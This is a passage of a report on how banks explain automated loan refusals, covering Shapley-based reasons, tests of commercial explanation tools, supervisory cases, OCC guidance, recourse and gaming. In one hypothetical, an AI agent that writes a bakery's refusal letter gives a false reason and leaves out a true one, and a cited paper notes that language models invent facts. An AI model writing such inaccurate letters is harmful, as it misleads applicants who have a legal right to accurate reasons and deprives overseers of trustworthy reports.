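Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone can also fail. Suppose a model applies a single penalty if a firm has unpaid tax or a court judgment against it, and an applicant has both. Removing only one would leave the penalty in place, so this ranking would give neither factor any weight. Shapley's rule would divide the penalty equally between them.

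The dispute is over what "principal reason" means. Shanklin and colleagues find that the Wells Fargo ranking makes sense if a principal reason is a factor with a large share of responsibility for the difference in scores. US rules don't adopt that definition, nor do they define a principal reason as whatever would help the applicant most. A lender that uses the ranking should therefore be able to explain why it suits a letter meant to help people correct errors and improve.

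### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

The same problem can make the two tests of faithfulness described earlier disagree. The first corrects only the named factors, and the second corrects everything else. Consider a one-year-old bakery with a ratio of 1.10 and 14 overdrawn days, and the first reference, with a ratio of 1.30, 5 overdrawn days and 3 years of trading:

| Reason given | Risk after correcting only this factor | Risk after correcting the other two | Shapley share |
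|---|---|---|---|
| Years of trading | 12% | 10% | 0.85 |
| Coverage ratio | 10% | 5% | 0.58 |
| Overdrawn days | 5% | 2% | 0.48 |

The two tests rank the three reasons in opposite orders. The first test puts overdrawn days first, because correcting them lowers the risk from 12% to 5%. The second puts years of trading first, because a short record alone keeps the risk at 10%.

Here the Shapley shares match the second test. A letter with two reasons would name the short trading record and the coverage ratio but omit the overdrawn days, the only factor that could get this bakery the loan if it alone changed. Using the closer reference, with a ratio of 1.20 and 8 overdrawn days, avoids this problem because it attributes the whole difference to the overdrawn days.

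Shanklin and colleagues examined eight published tests and found that each combines three choices: which altered applications to compare with the original, which changes in the score count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They conclude that the tests usually disagree because they measure different claims, rather than because some measure the same thing badly. A list of reasons might mean that the refusal depended on these factors, or that these factors were enough for a refusal. The best single reason for the young bakery is its overdrawn days under the first meaning and its short trading record under the second.

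An auditor checking a bank's letters therefore has to decide what the letters claim before choosing a test. The paper offers no general answer. For US letters, it supports using a reference point near the cut-off but does not settle how to treat combined effects.

### Tests of commercial explanation tools

Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested explanation tools that companies sell to lenders. They worked with FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that tests financial technology. Their team used credit bureau records to build several models to predict credit card default. The complex models, boosted trees and a neural network, used 652 characteristics, and the simple ones used 44.

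The team picked 3,000 applicants whose default risk the boosted trees put above 10%. Five companies each used a tool to name four reasons for each refusal, and the team added four free tools. Six of the nine tools used SHAP. The other three used LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one applicant and takes the reasons from that model.

Nobody knew the true reasons, so the team used two indirect tests. The first looked for another applicant with nearly the same values for the four named characteristics. If those four explained the refusal, the model should refuse the other applicant too. The second test improved the four characteristics and measured how far the risk fell. These are the average results for the complex models:

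| Source of the four reasons | Similar applicants whom the model accepts | Change in risk after improvement | Refused applicants who then pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest harmful effects | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Picked at random | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

On the complex models, LIME did little better than picking reasons at random. On a simple weighted-sum model, the tools were closer, and LIME did better than SHAP on the second test.

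The best SHAP tools ranked characteristics by how much they raised the risk. Two others ranked them by the size of the effect in either direction, so they could list a characteristic that had helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. For these two tools, the model accepted 15% to 24% of the similar applicants, compared with at most 6% for the best tools. A bank therefore cannot show that its reasons are accurate just by saying that it uses SHAP.

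Even good tools often gave different reasons for the same refusal. For the complex models, the four best tools agreed on an average of only 1.8 out of 4 reasons. Much of the disagreement disappeared when the team combined similar characteristics, such as different measures of a card balance. This result supports the grouping step in the Wells Fargo method.

Even with the best tool, improving the four characteristics given as reasons got at most 15% of refused applicants past the complex models. Many of the others were probably far above the cut-off, and any four characteristics have a limited effect in a model with hundreds of overlapping ones.

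The card applications were from 2011 and 2012, and both the models and the tools have probably improved since the tests. The credit bureau made the team hide the names of some characteristics, so the tests covered the tools' output but not the wording of actual letters.

*Model Explainability* (2025), a white paper by Zest AI, one of the companies that took part, describes a newer check of one of Zest AI's own lending models. The company replaced the characteristics behind each stated reason with values from approved borrowers, then recalculated the score and the reasons. For the eight reasons listed, this improved the score by 15% to 53% on average and moved the reason down 5 to 16 places in the ranking.

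This suggests that the stated reasons did affect the score. It doesn't show that the letters included everything important, because the check covers only the reasons the tool named. In the example from Shanklin and colleagues, late payments and credit checks would both pass, and the check wouldn't reveal that card use was missing. Zest AI also sells the method it was testing.

Zest AI argues in its white paper that readable models have little advantage, because lenders use computers to find the reasons for a decision even when the model is simple. This is a fair point about a scorecard with forty characteristics, but not about a tree with four leaves. Zest AI also claims that choosing a readable model almost always means losing significant accuracy, but on FICO's consumer data, Duke's readable points model was as accurate as boosted trees.

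### Imitating the model with a small tree

A bank could also take its reasons from a small tree or rule list that imitates its complex model. It would build the tree or list with the usual programs, but train it on the complex model's approvals and refusals instead of on which past borrowers defaulted. LIME also imitates the complex model, but fits a separate, simpler model for each applicant. Its poor results are a reason for caution about imitations, though they are not a direct test of trees.

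Suppose the bank's boosted model uses a firm's district, which closely tracks its owner's ethnic origin, but the bank leaves the district out when it trains the imitation. Of 100 firms with a coverage ratio below 1.25 and more than 10 overdrawn days, 40 come from one district, and the boosted model refuses all of them. It refuses only 30 of the other 60. That makes 70 refusals among the 100, so the imitation has a leaf that declines all 100 firms.

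The 40 firms from that district would then receive letters citing their coverage ratio and overdrawn days. All 40 would have both weaknesses, and both may have raised their scores. But the boosted model approves half of the firms in other districts with the same two weaknesses, so some of the 40 would probably have been approved elsewhere, though their owners would have no reason to suspect it.

Shanklin and colleagues note that a lender could give an innocent-looking reason when a protected characteristic was the real basis for a refusal. Congress wanted written reasons partly to discourage discrimination, and an unfaithful letter defeats that purpose. The bank in this example might leave out the district without intending to deceive anyone, simply because it wants reasons that business owners can understand.

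Measuring how often the imitation agrees with the complex model won't reliably reveal the problem, because the two could agree on 95% of all applications even if the complex model based many of the shared refusals on the district. Changing the district in the boosted model and running it again would reveal the problem, as would a Shapley calculation that treats the district as a separate factor. But if the bank grouped the district with sales figures under a label such as "market conditions", the applicant still couldn't tell from the letter that the district had mattered.

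In a 2022 circular, since withdrawn, the CFPB told lenders to validate the accuracy of explanations that approximate a model, and Regulation B still requires accurate reasons. A bank can use an imitation to give staff an overview of the model, but it would need other evidence before putting the imitation's reasons in a letter. In the hybrid trees of Nemecek and colleagues, the small tree is at least part of the decision, because it determines which boosted model assesses the firm.

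### What each approach guarantees under US rules

If a tree makes the decision, the branch a firm follows contains only tests that the model applied to that firm. Once the bank has removed unnecessary conditions, the rest are enough for a refusal, and anyone with a copy of the tree can confirm this without choosing a reference profile. But if eight conditions remain, the tree doesn't show which are the principal ones, and a firm may have more than one sufficient set of reasons.

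An exact Shapley calculation with a fixed reference gives a factor a share only if changing it alters the model's score for at least one of the mixed profiles, so the bank won't name a factor that the model didn't use. The shares also rank the factors, which a branch of a decision tree doesn't do. But the named factors may not be enough for a refusal, and correcting them may not lead to approval. The list may also omit a principal reason, because a different reference can produce a different list.

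The Wells Fargo researchers object to trees because a tree's score jumps at each limit, so two almost identical applicants can get very different scores. The bakery's tree gives a firm with a low coverage ratio a 5% risk at 10 overdrawn days and a 12% risk at 11. They argue that no bank could justify such a jump to applicants. The jump is hard to defend as an estimate of risk, but any model with a cut-off treats some nearly identical firms differently, since a firm just above 8% is refused and one just below gets a loan. With a tree, the bank can at least tell the applicant exactly where the limit is.

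A bank with a complex model can add some of the tree's guarantees by running the model a few more times. It can set every factor except the named ones to its reference value and check whether the model's output is still a refusal. If it is, the named factors are enough for a refusal relative to that reference. The bank can also set each factor to its reference value separately and add to the letter any that would have reversed the decision. For the one-year-old bakery, the bank would then put the overdrawn days back in the letter.

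## What supervisors found when they checked lenders' explanations

Most of the checks described so far involve running the model again, which applicants can't do, so an owner who receives a plausible but wrong reason will probably never find out. Supervisors are in the best position to notice such errors because they can demand both the letters and the model. In 2025 two US authorities published findings from examinations of lenders' models. Both cases concern consumer credit, so they don't show how accurate banks' letters to firms are.

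### The CFPB's examinations of card and car lenders

The CFPB inspects lenders and publishes some of its findings without naming the lenders. An edition of its *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), published on January 17, three days before the change of administration, covers lenders that used credit-scoring models, including some built with machine learning. *CFPB Examinations Highlight Fair Lending Risks in Credit Scoring Models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Financial Services Perspectives, describes them as credit card and auto lenders. The report's legal basis was the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which also cover the bakery.

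Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025) reports that the bureau wanted lenders to rigorously test and validate the reasons in their notices, search for less discriminatory models, and be more critical of alternative data. The article adds that the bureau was most sceptical of data with no direct link to how people handle their money, because such data can stand in for a protected characteristic.

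Supervisors questioned the lenders' evidence for the reasons they gave. Financial Services Perspectives writes that the models "may result in violations", which is a weaker claim than saying particular letters were false. A lender that has never tested its reasons may still be giving the right ones, but neither the lender nor the examiner can know whether it is.

The bureau repeated in the report that the law has no exception for advanced technology. The Law Monitor says it knows of nobody in the industry who had suggested there was one. The disagreement is over how much proof a lender needs.

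How an examiner can check the stated reasons depends heavily on the model. With the bakery bank's small tree, an examiner could take 100 refusal letters, look up each firm's figures and compare the stated reasons with the branch. With boosted trees, the bank would first have to choose a reference profile and decide what the reasons in its letters mean. Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation suggests that letters could then pass a check against one comparison group and fail against another. If an examiner tells the bank to "validate" its reasons without choosing the test, those choices remain unsettled.

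### Massachusetts and Earnest

Earnest Operations, a student loan company, agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that it failed to reduce the risk of its AI models harming non-white and non-citizen applicants (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The models helped decide who could borrow, on what terms and at what price (DLA Piper, *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models*, 2025).

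ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) describes a three-stage process that Earnest had used since 2014. The process included "knockout rules", similar to the policy rules at the bakery's bank.

The legal basis was the state's consumer protection act. The settlement was an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a formal promise made in place of a court order, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. DLA Piper reports that Earnest must also set up and maintain a detailed governance structure for its models.

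The main allegation concerned who the models harmed rather than what Earnest told the people it refused. The title of the attorney general's announcement also mentions "other consumer protection violations". *State Fair Lending Enforcement Is Heating Up*, a blog post by the compliance software company Ncontracts, lists accurate adverse action notices among its lessons from the case. That is weak evidence that Earnest's notices played some part.

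When a lender decides in several stages, its letters can give reasons from the wrong stage. Suppose the bakery's bank automatically rejects a firm for unpaid tax, but its letter-writing software always takes the reasons from the classifier. The firm gets a letter about its coverage ratio. The ratio may well be low and have counted against the firm in the classifier, but the bank rejected the firm at an earlier stage, so the letter gives the wrong reason under Regulation B. An examiner would not find this mistake by testing only the classifier, and would have to check which stage rejected each firm.

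The case also shows that a state can act without federal help. State laws like the one Massachusetts used matter more now that the federal effects test is gone.

### The model risk guidance of April 2026

US bank supervisors also see models as a source of risk to the bank. A model that underestimates defaults can lose a bank a lot of money, so supervisors have long wanted banks to test their models independently and keep records of the tests. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued new guidance on this with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC on April 17, 2026 (OCC, 2026).

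The guidance replaced a 2011 text that also had no legal force but was very influential. RiskTemplate (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that examiners treated the old text as a checklist and formally criticised banks for gaps such as missing validation records. The blog quotes the new guidance: "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act against unsafe practices, and a bank that gives false reasons still breaks Regulation B. But examiners are now less likely to criticise a bank for missing paperwork alone, even though they need that paperwork to trace how the bank arrived at its reasons.

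Charles River Associates (2026), a consultancy, expects the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank could also be covered if it relies heavily on vendors' models for credit decisions. The FDIC's group of large banks starts at $10 billion. Many banks in that group automate small business lending, but the guidance may not apply to some of them.

The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* quotes the guidance's explanation that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Decision trees and boosted trees are neither generative nor agentic, so the guidance still covers them.

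Even where model risk work applies, it is a poor substitute for checking letters. Validators mainly check whether a model does its job well enough for the bank to rely on it. A boosted model could predict defaults very well while the bank took the reasons in its letters from a small tree that imitates the model badly. The bank would lose no money from this, so a reviewer focused on losses might never read the letters.

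### A framework for "super intelligence"

The OCC partly filled the gap for newer AI on November 4, 2026, with a framework for its examiners called *Super Intelligence* (2026). The term follows a recent executive order and covers everything that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, plus the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The older legal definition includes machine-based systems that make predictions or decisions for human-defined goals, so the new term arguably covers even the bakery bank's three-question decision tree. But the OCC explains in a footnote that the framework is mainly about generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance deals with the others.

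The OCC's framework sets no binding rules. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't even expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Banks may still pay attention to it, because they typically comply closely with such guidance, according to Schroeder's Reuters report *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

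The OCC puts credit decisions first in its list of uses, ahead of payments and fraud detection, but gives explanations much less attention. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability as one of nine factors that a bank could consider when it classifies a system's risk. The OCC acknowledges that a system's complexity and opacity may make an outcome harder to explain, but says the bank's legal obligations stay the same. The summary does not indicate that examiners get a way to tell whether a particular explanation is accurate.

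Suppose the bakery's bank lets an AI agent write its refusal letters. The agent receives the correct branch of the decision tree, rewords it in a friendly tone, and tells the bakery that it has "limited cash flow and a short history with us". The second reason is false, and the letter leaves out the overdrawn days.

In the OCC's example of how examiners should think about risk, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The letter-writing agent is somewhere between the two because it only drafts text, but the text goes to an applicant with a legal right to accurate reasons. An employee who approved every letter would be what the OCC calls a human in the loop, but would catch this error only by comparing the letter with the branch of the decision tree.

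Three texts now bear on the bakery's letter:

| | Regulation B | Model risk guidance | OCC framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding on the bank? | Yes | No | No |
| Applies if a tree or boosted model makes the decision? | Yes | Yes, mainly at large banks | Only loosely |
| Applies if an AI agent writes the letter? | Yes | No | Yes, at banks the OCC supervises |

### The reaction to the framework

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks the OCC's AI guidance for banks leaves borrowers unprotected. Its main objection is that the guidance doesn't address the risk that a model rejects creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), an article based on the group's press release. In a separate report the group called for a guaranteed explanation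 of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models.

The objection is partly fair. The OCC acknowledges that outcomes can be hard to explain but leaves each bank to decide what to do about it. But US law already guarantees most of what the group wants. Better Markets (2026) itself wrote in August that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires specific, accurate reasons and that regulators should enforce it. A guarantee would still add something for businesses, which may now have to ask for the reasons behind a decision. Audits would add more, since an outsider with access to the model can find errors that no applicant could, though the auditor would still have to decide what counts as an accurate reason.

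Better Markets also complains that the framework omits the responsibility of boards and senior managers, and that it is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The first complaint seems overstated, because Morrison Foerster's summary says the board and senior management "may" identify accountable executives and assign responsibilities. The OCC therefore mentions them but requires nothing of them. The second complaint has some basis, because the OCC tells examiners that banks don't need a separate risk appetite (a limit on how much risk they accept) for super intelligence, but elsewhere suggests that the board may set one.

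Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, gave a broader warning in a speech in Milan on November 16, *some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI developers struggle to make models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable". He also wanted to reduce the risk that AI reinforces bias in consumer lending. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) warns more specifically that records of rent and employment can act as proxies for unfair lending.

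Most of Barr's speech was about markets and cyberattacks, and his remarks on lending concerned consumers. He also does not set the Fed's supervisory policy. In July the Fed's top regulator, Michelle Bowman, said that banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman*).

### The case for relying on existing rules

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in September, before the OCC published its framework, that examiners already have usable tools (*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, 2026). FinRegLab (2026) likewise starts from existing law, noting that machine learning models must comply with the same credit laws as any others, and that lenders can meet their duty by validating a particular explanation technique in the context where they use it.

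Regulation B applies equally to a loan officer, a decision tree and an AI agent, whether or not the tree counts as AI. In 2025, the CFPB's examiners did not need an AI law to question the reasons lenders gave.

A rule requiring accurate explanations works only if someone checks them. The CFPB has since withdrawn its circulars on complex models, and supervisors no longer criticize a lender solely for departing from the model risk guidance. The existing rules seem adequate for the bakery's letter, but there is no reason to expect that anyone will compare the letter with the model.

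### Why refused firms rarely appear in such cases

Neither of the 2025 cases involved a refused business, and there are several likely reasons.

Authorities with limited staff focus on the lending that affects the most people. If 6% of refusal letters give a wrong reason, a credit card company that refuses 100,000 people a year misleads 6,000 of them, while a bank whose classifier refuses 150 firms misleads 9. The business loans are larger and the harm to each firm may be greater, but 9 letters don't look like a pattern. Many business refusals also involve a loan officer, and those letters are harder to prove wrong because the examiner has to find out why the officer refused the loan.

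Examiners may also have no letter to check, because a bank doesn't have to send its reasons to a firm that never asks for them. If the firm is in the upper revenue tier, the bank may have discarded the file too, so an examiner who arrives in September may find nothing about a refusal in March. Credit card companies, however, often send the reasons with the refusal, so examiners have thousands of letters to compare.

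Massachusetts acted under a consumer protection act, and European data protection authorities can't act on behalf of a refused company. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, however, covers companies, so US supervisors could examine business notices the way the CFPB examined consumer notices.

Supervisors may already have checked the letters lenders send to business applicants. US bank examinations are confidential, and a supervisor who finds bad letters can tell the bank to fix them without publishing anything. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that business letters are accurate or that nobody has checked them.

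## Whether the stated reasons help a declined applicant

Supervisors look mainly at consumer lending, so the person most likely to question a wrong refusal of a business loan is the owner who receives the refusal letter. The owner can challenge the decision, change something about the firm and reapply, or try another lender, and a letter that helps with one of these can be poor for another.

### Whether people notice a wrong decision

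*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, tested whether people can spot mistakes in automated consumer credit decisions. The 8,860 participants were UK adults from an online panel.

Each participant judged five invented applications. For each one, they saw the applicant's true details, the algorithm's decision and an explanation, then chose whether to accept or challenge the decision. They earned money for correct answers. The algorithm was a decision tree the team built from real credit files.

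The team randomly gave each participant one of four kinds of explanation:

- **Data:** all the data available to the algorithm, where they came from and the average for past applicants, but not how the algorithm used them.
- **Factors:** only the factors the algorithm used, with their importance and whether they helped or hurt.
- **Both:** the factors used, with their importance and direction, plus their sources and averages.
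- **Both plus the rule:** the same, with the exact rule that decided the case.

The algorithm decided two of the five applications correctly and wrongly refused the other three. In the first wrong refusal, its data included a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. In the second, it used only debt collection accounts and left out favourable facts such as an income of £180,000. In the third, it didn't take into account an income of £280,000.

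| | Data | Factors | Both | Both plus the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged the refusal based on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Correct answers on all five applications | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Felt confident they could challenge a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

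Nearly everyone noticed the wrong data. But the more participants learned about the algorithm's logic, the less often they noticed that the logic was bad, even though they felt more confident. Of the people who saw only the data, 94% accepted the one correct refusal, so they weren't simply challenging every decision. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it instead of asking whether the rule is sensible, but they didn't design the experiment to test this.

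The results for the last two refusals need some caution because the team called a refusal wrong if it didn't match their own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment, and participants could only guess at that. A rule that looks harsh in one case may still be sound on average. Every group received some explanation, so the experiment can't measure how much better an explanation is than none.

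For the bakery, the results support putting its own figures in the letter, so that the owner can check the 14 overdrawn days against the bank statements. This check is harder than the participants' task, because they had the true details in front of them. The case for including the limit of 10 is more mixed, because it gives the owner a target but might also make them less likely to object that all 14 days fell in the month when the oven broke down. A limit would help most with working out how to get approved next time, which participants didn't have to do.

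People who saw just the data made fewer mistakes than the other groups, but only 62% of them thought they had enough information, compared with 74% to 78% of the other groups. Asking people whether they liked the explanations would therefore have given a misleading answer.

### True reasons that lead nowhere

An owner who accepts that the bank was right will look for recourse, which is a change the firm can make that would turn the refusal into an approval. Even an accurate reason may not identify such a change. The firm may be unable to change the stated factor, or to change it enough, or another factor may still lead to a refusal.

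Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, propose a way to measure this. The responsiveness score of a characteristic is

*μ*ⱼ = Pr(the model approves | the applicant makes a random possible change to characteristic *j*)

To calculate it, the lender first sets limits on what can change. An applicant can't get younger, for example, and the number of late payments must be a whole number. The lender then lists every value the applicant could reach, runs the model on each, and counts the approvals. If there are too many values to list, it takes a random sample.

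Suppose the bakery can't raise its coverage ratio above 1.20 within a year, because its loan payments are fixed and its sales are steady. Its scores, with the ratio in steps of 0.01, are then:

| Characteristic | Now | Reachable values | Values that win approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdrawn days | 14 | 0 to 13 | 0 to 10 | 11/14 = 79% |
| Coverage ratio | 1.10 | 1.11 to 1.20 | None | 0% |
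| Years of trading | 3 | 4 | None | 0% |

Both of the bank's reasons were true, but only the one about overdrawn days gives the bakery a way to get the loan. If the bakery could reach a ratio of 1.30, 6 of 20 values would win approval, giving the ratio a score of 30%. The 79% is not the bakery's chance of success, because the calculation treats going from 14 overdrawn days to none as being as likely as going from 14 to 13.

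Cheon and colleagues calculated these scores for three sets of consumer credit data, including FICO's home equity data. They compared them with letters that gave the four characteristics with the highest SHAP or LIME scores as reasons. These are the results for gradient-boosted trees and SHAP:

| | FICO home equity | German consumer loans | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants with no route to approval | 53.1% | 11.8% | 11.5% |
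| One change could be enough | 25.3% | 68.2% | 76.0% |
| Two or more changes needed | 21.6% | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| Letters in which no reason could win approval alone | 82.3% | 99.1% | 43.3% |
| The same, leaving out characteristics nobody can change | 79.6% | 67.3% | 30.6% |

The fourth row understates SHAP's performance on two of the datasets. On FICO's data, only 25.3% of refused applicants could succeed by changing one characteristic, so no method could have identified such a change for the rest. SHAP identified at least one for 17.7% of all refused applicants, or about 70% of those for whom one existed. The second share was about 75% on Give Me Some Credit but only about 1% on the German data, partly because applicants there could change just 9 of the 36 characteristics.

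The study also counts a reason as useless unless fixing that problem alone would get the loan approved, although an applicant who fixed two of the named problems might succeed. But Cheon and colleagues ruled out only changes that are impossible for anyone, so real applicants probably have fewer ways to get approved than the table suggests.

The share of refused applicants who had no route to approval depended heavily on the model. On FICO's data, it was 53.1% for boosted trees and 22.2% for a simple weighted sum. A bank that wants refused applicants to have a route to approval could therefore compare models on this figure before choosing one.

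Some of the changes that would win approval made little sense. One applicant who was using 99% of their credit limit would have got a loan at 66% but not at 55%. Another, with a monthly income of 4,100, could win approval by changing their income only if it fell by at least 581. Similarly, the bakery's bank would approve the florist at a lower coverage ratio. On a version of the Give Me Some Credit data with exact amounts, fewer than 7% of SHAP and LIME letters gave even one reason for which changing that factor alone could win approval, any change beyond some threshold would work, and the change was in the direction people would expect.

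Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders use responsiveness scores rather than SHAP, and say lenders could withhold explanations from applicants who have no way to get approved. A US lender can't do either, because it must give its principal reasons even if the applicant can't change them. The bakery's notice must therefore mention the coverage ratio. Withholding reasons would also hurt an applicant whose data were wrong. A bank could instead give its principal reasons first and then say which change, if any, would have been enough for approval.

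### When the bank changes its model

The bakery may need most of a year to get down to 10 overdrawn days, and the bank may retrain its decision tree on newer loans in the meantime.

Suppose the new tree is the almost equally good one whose first test is whether the owner paid a card late. If the owner did, and the bakery's ratio is still 1.10, the bank will decline the loan again even though the owner did what the letter recommended, because firms in that branch need a ratio of 1.40. The letter was still accurate if it said "we would have approved", but not if it said "we will approve".

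A bank could promise to apply the old tree to any firm that follows its advice within a year, but this could cost it money. The new tree puts the bakery's risk at 11%, and at that risk the bank expects to lose 1.50 on every 100 it lends (4 × 0.89 − 46 × 0.11). The bank might accept such losses on a few firms to keep its advice reliable, but probably not if the new tree had found a serious danger.

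### Gaming the limits

Another reason for bankers to keep their limits vague is that applicants could use exact limits to game the model. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes recourse as changing both the decision and the fact behind it, so that the applicant gets the loan and repays it. An applicant who changes only the decision is gaming the model. For example, the bakery could open an account at a second bank and run its overdraft there. The first bank would then count fewer overdrawn days, although the bakery would be just as short of cash.

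How much the bank loses when firms hide their cash problems depends on how many do it. Suppose that firms that fix their problems have a 5% risk of default, while firms that only hide them have a 12% risk. If a share *g* of the firms that act on the letter only hide their problems, the average risk is 5% + 7% × *g*. This reaches the 8% cut-off when *g* is 3/7, so the bank still makes money on these firms as a group if fewer than about 43% of them are hiding problems.

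Hidden overdrafts can also hurt honest firms, because they will make overdrawn days look like a weaker warning sign when the bank retrains its tree. The program may then replace the question about overdrawn days with another, and a firm that is halfway through reducing its overdraft can no longer qualify for a loan that way.

Keeping the limits secret is a crude defence, because it also hides them from honest owners. The bank could instead use factors that are hard to fake, or ask for statements from all of a firm's accounts. It could also tell each declined firm only the limits that affected its own case, though a loan broker could still reconstruct a small tree from several decline letters.

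### Does the law ask for the wrong thing?

Several papers from 2026 express doubt that the explanations European law requires help the people who receive them. According to the SmarterArticles blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber finds that the academic literature meant to connect the law with explanation methods mostly fails to do so. All three had worked on this connection before. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) derives separate requirements for explanations from several areas of law, including data protection, fiduciary duties and product liability.

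The best objection to the review is that the two fields do sometimes overlap. The EU court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result, which is roughly a counterfactual explanation, a method already well known from a 2018 law journal article. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) compares general explanation methods with what the EU AI Act requires.

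Still, *Institutionalizing explainability in credit scoring*, a policy letter about retail lending by Bauer, Franke and colleagues, criticizes current rules for not settling what counts as a sufficient explanation, how anyone can verify that it is faithful, or how to prevent lenders from framing it to their own advantage. Shanklin and colleagues add that explanations calculated after a decision can be ambiguous, which can let a lender pick ones that are hard to contest. For instance, the bakery's bank could choose a reference profile that makes the coverage ratio the main reason, because the owner is less likely to find an error in a ratio than in a count of days.

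### Explanation and justification

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, criticises the legal requirements on different grounds, calling purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because lenders comply on paper while the applicant learns nothing useful. Górski distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from how they justify it. A judge doesn't have to describe the brain activity behind a ruling, but must give reasons based on the facts and the law. A judge who relies on an expert can't just write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a score should have to meet the same standard.

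A proper justification would set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them to the decision. Górski also cites European guidelines under which a firm should explain which kinds of data it used, why they are relevant, and how they led to the decision. Figures about the model as a whole don't explain an individual decision and can mislead. For example, income might have the most weight across all applicants, while a particular refusal depended on credit history.

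Górski relies mainly on the EU's consumer credit directive, which doesn't cover business loans. The argument could still help a sole trader, because the GDPR has similar wording about the logic of a decision.

The serious danger in asking for justifications is that a bank can write a convincing one for a decision it made on other grounds. The bank whose boosted model refused firms from one district, for example, could argue persuasively from low coverage ratios and frequent overdrafts, cite its loan conditions in support, and never mention the district. Górski wants the justification in addition to the explanation, which is right only if the justification has to use the factors identified in the explanation. The paper also suggests that language models could write justifications, though it warns that they sometimes invent facts.

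Belton and colleagues' results count partly against Górski's view and partly in favour of it. Ordinary people understood simple explanations fairly well. At least 86% in every group knew whether debt collection accounts helped or hurt an application, and over 90% spotted the incorrect data. But seeing the rule made people worse at judging whether it was sensible, and a justification might have helped them with that.

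A bank using the bakery's tree can explain and justify a refusal in two sentences: "Your coverage ratio was below 1.25 and your account was overdrawn on more than 10 days. Of our past borrowers with such figures, 12% defaulted, and we lose money when more than 8% do." US law requires only the facts in the first sentence, but the second lets the owner dispute the 8% threshold or argue that a broken oven shouldn't put the bakery in the same group as those borrowers.

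### What would show that a refusal was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what evidence should lead a lender, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. They distinguish two ways a refusal can be wrong. It is wrong in outcome if the firm would have repaid, as about 88% of the firms in the bakery's leaf would, though nobody can tell which ones when the bank decides. It is wrong on the evidence if the firm's true risk, given its true figures, is below the bank's cut-off.

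The main result is that common explanation methods can't establish either kind of error. People usually judge an explanation by rules of thumb, such as that similar firms should get similar answers or that a better ratio should never hurt. If an explanation conflicts with a correct rule, the model has made a mistake about some firm similar to the applicant, but not necessarily about the applicant itself.

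For example, the bank would approve the florist at a ratio of 1.20 but not at 1.40, so the owner can rightly conclude that something is wrong with the tree. But if young firms with low ratios default 11% of the time, as supposed earlier, the mistake is approving the florist at 1.20, and the bank was right by its own standard to refuse the loan.

Freiesleben and colleagues then describe three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal.

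**Wrong data.** If the bakery proves it had 10 overdrawn days instead of 14, and the bank's model approves a firm with 10, the bank can't defend the refusal without questioning its model. To find such cases, applicants should be able to see their data and run the model on a limited number of other values.

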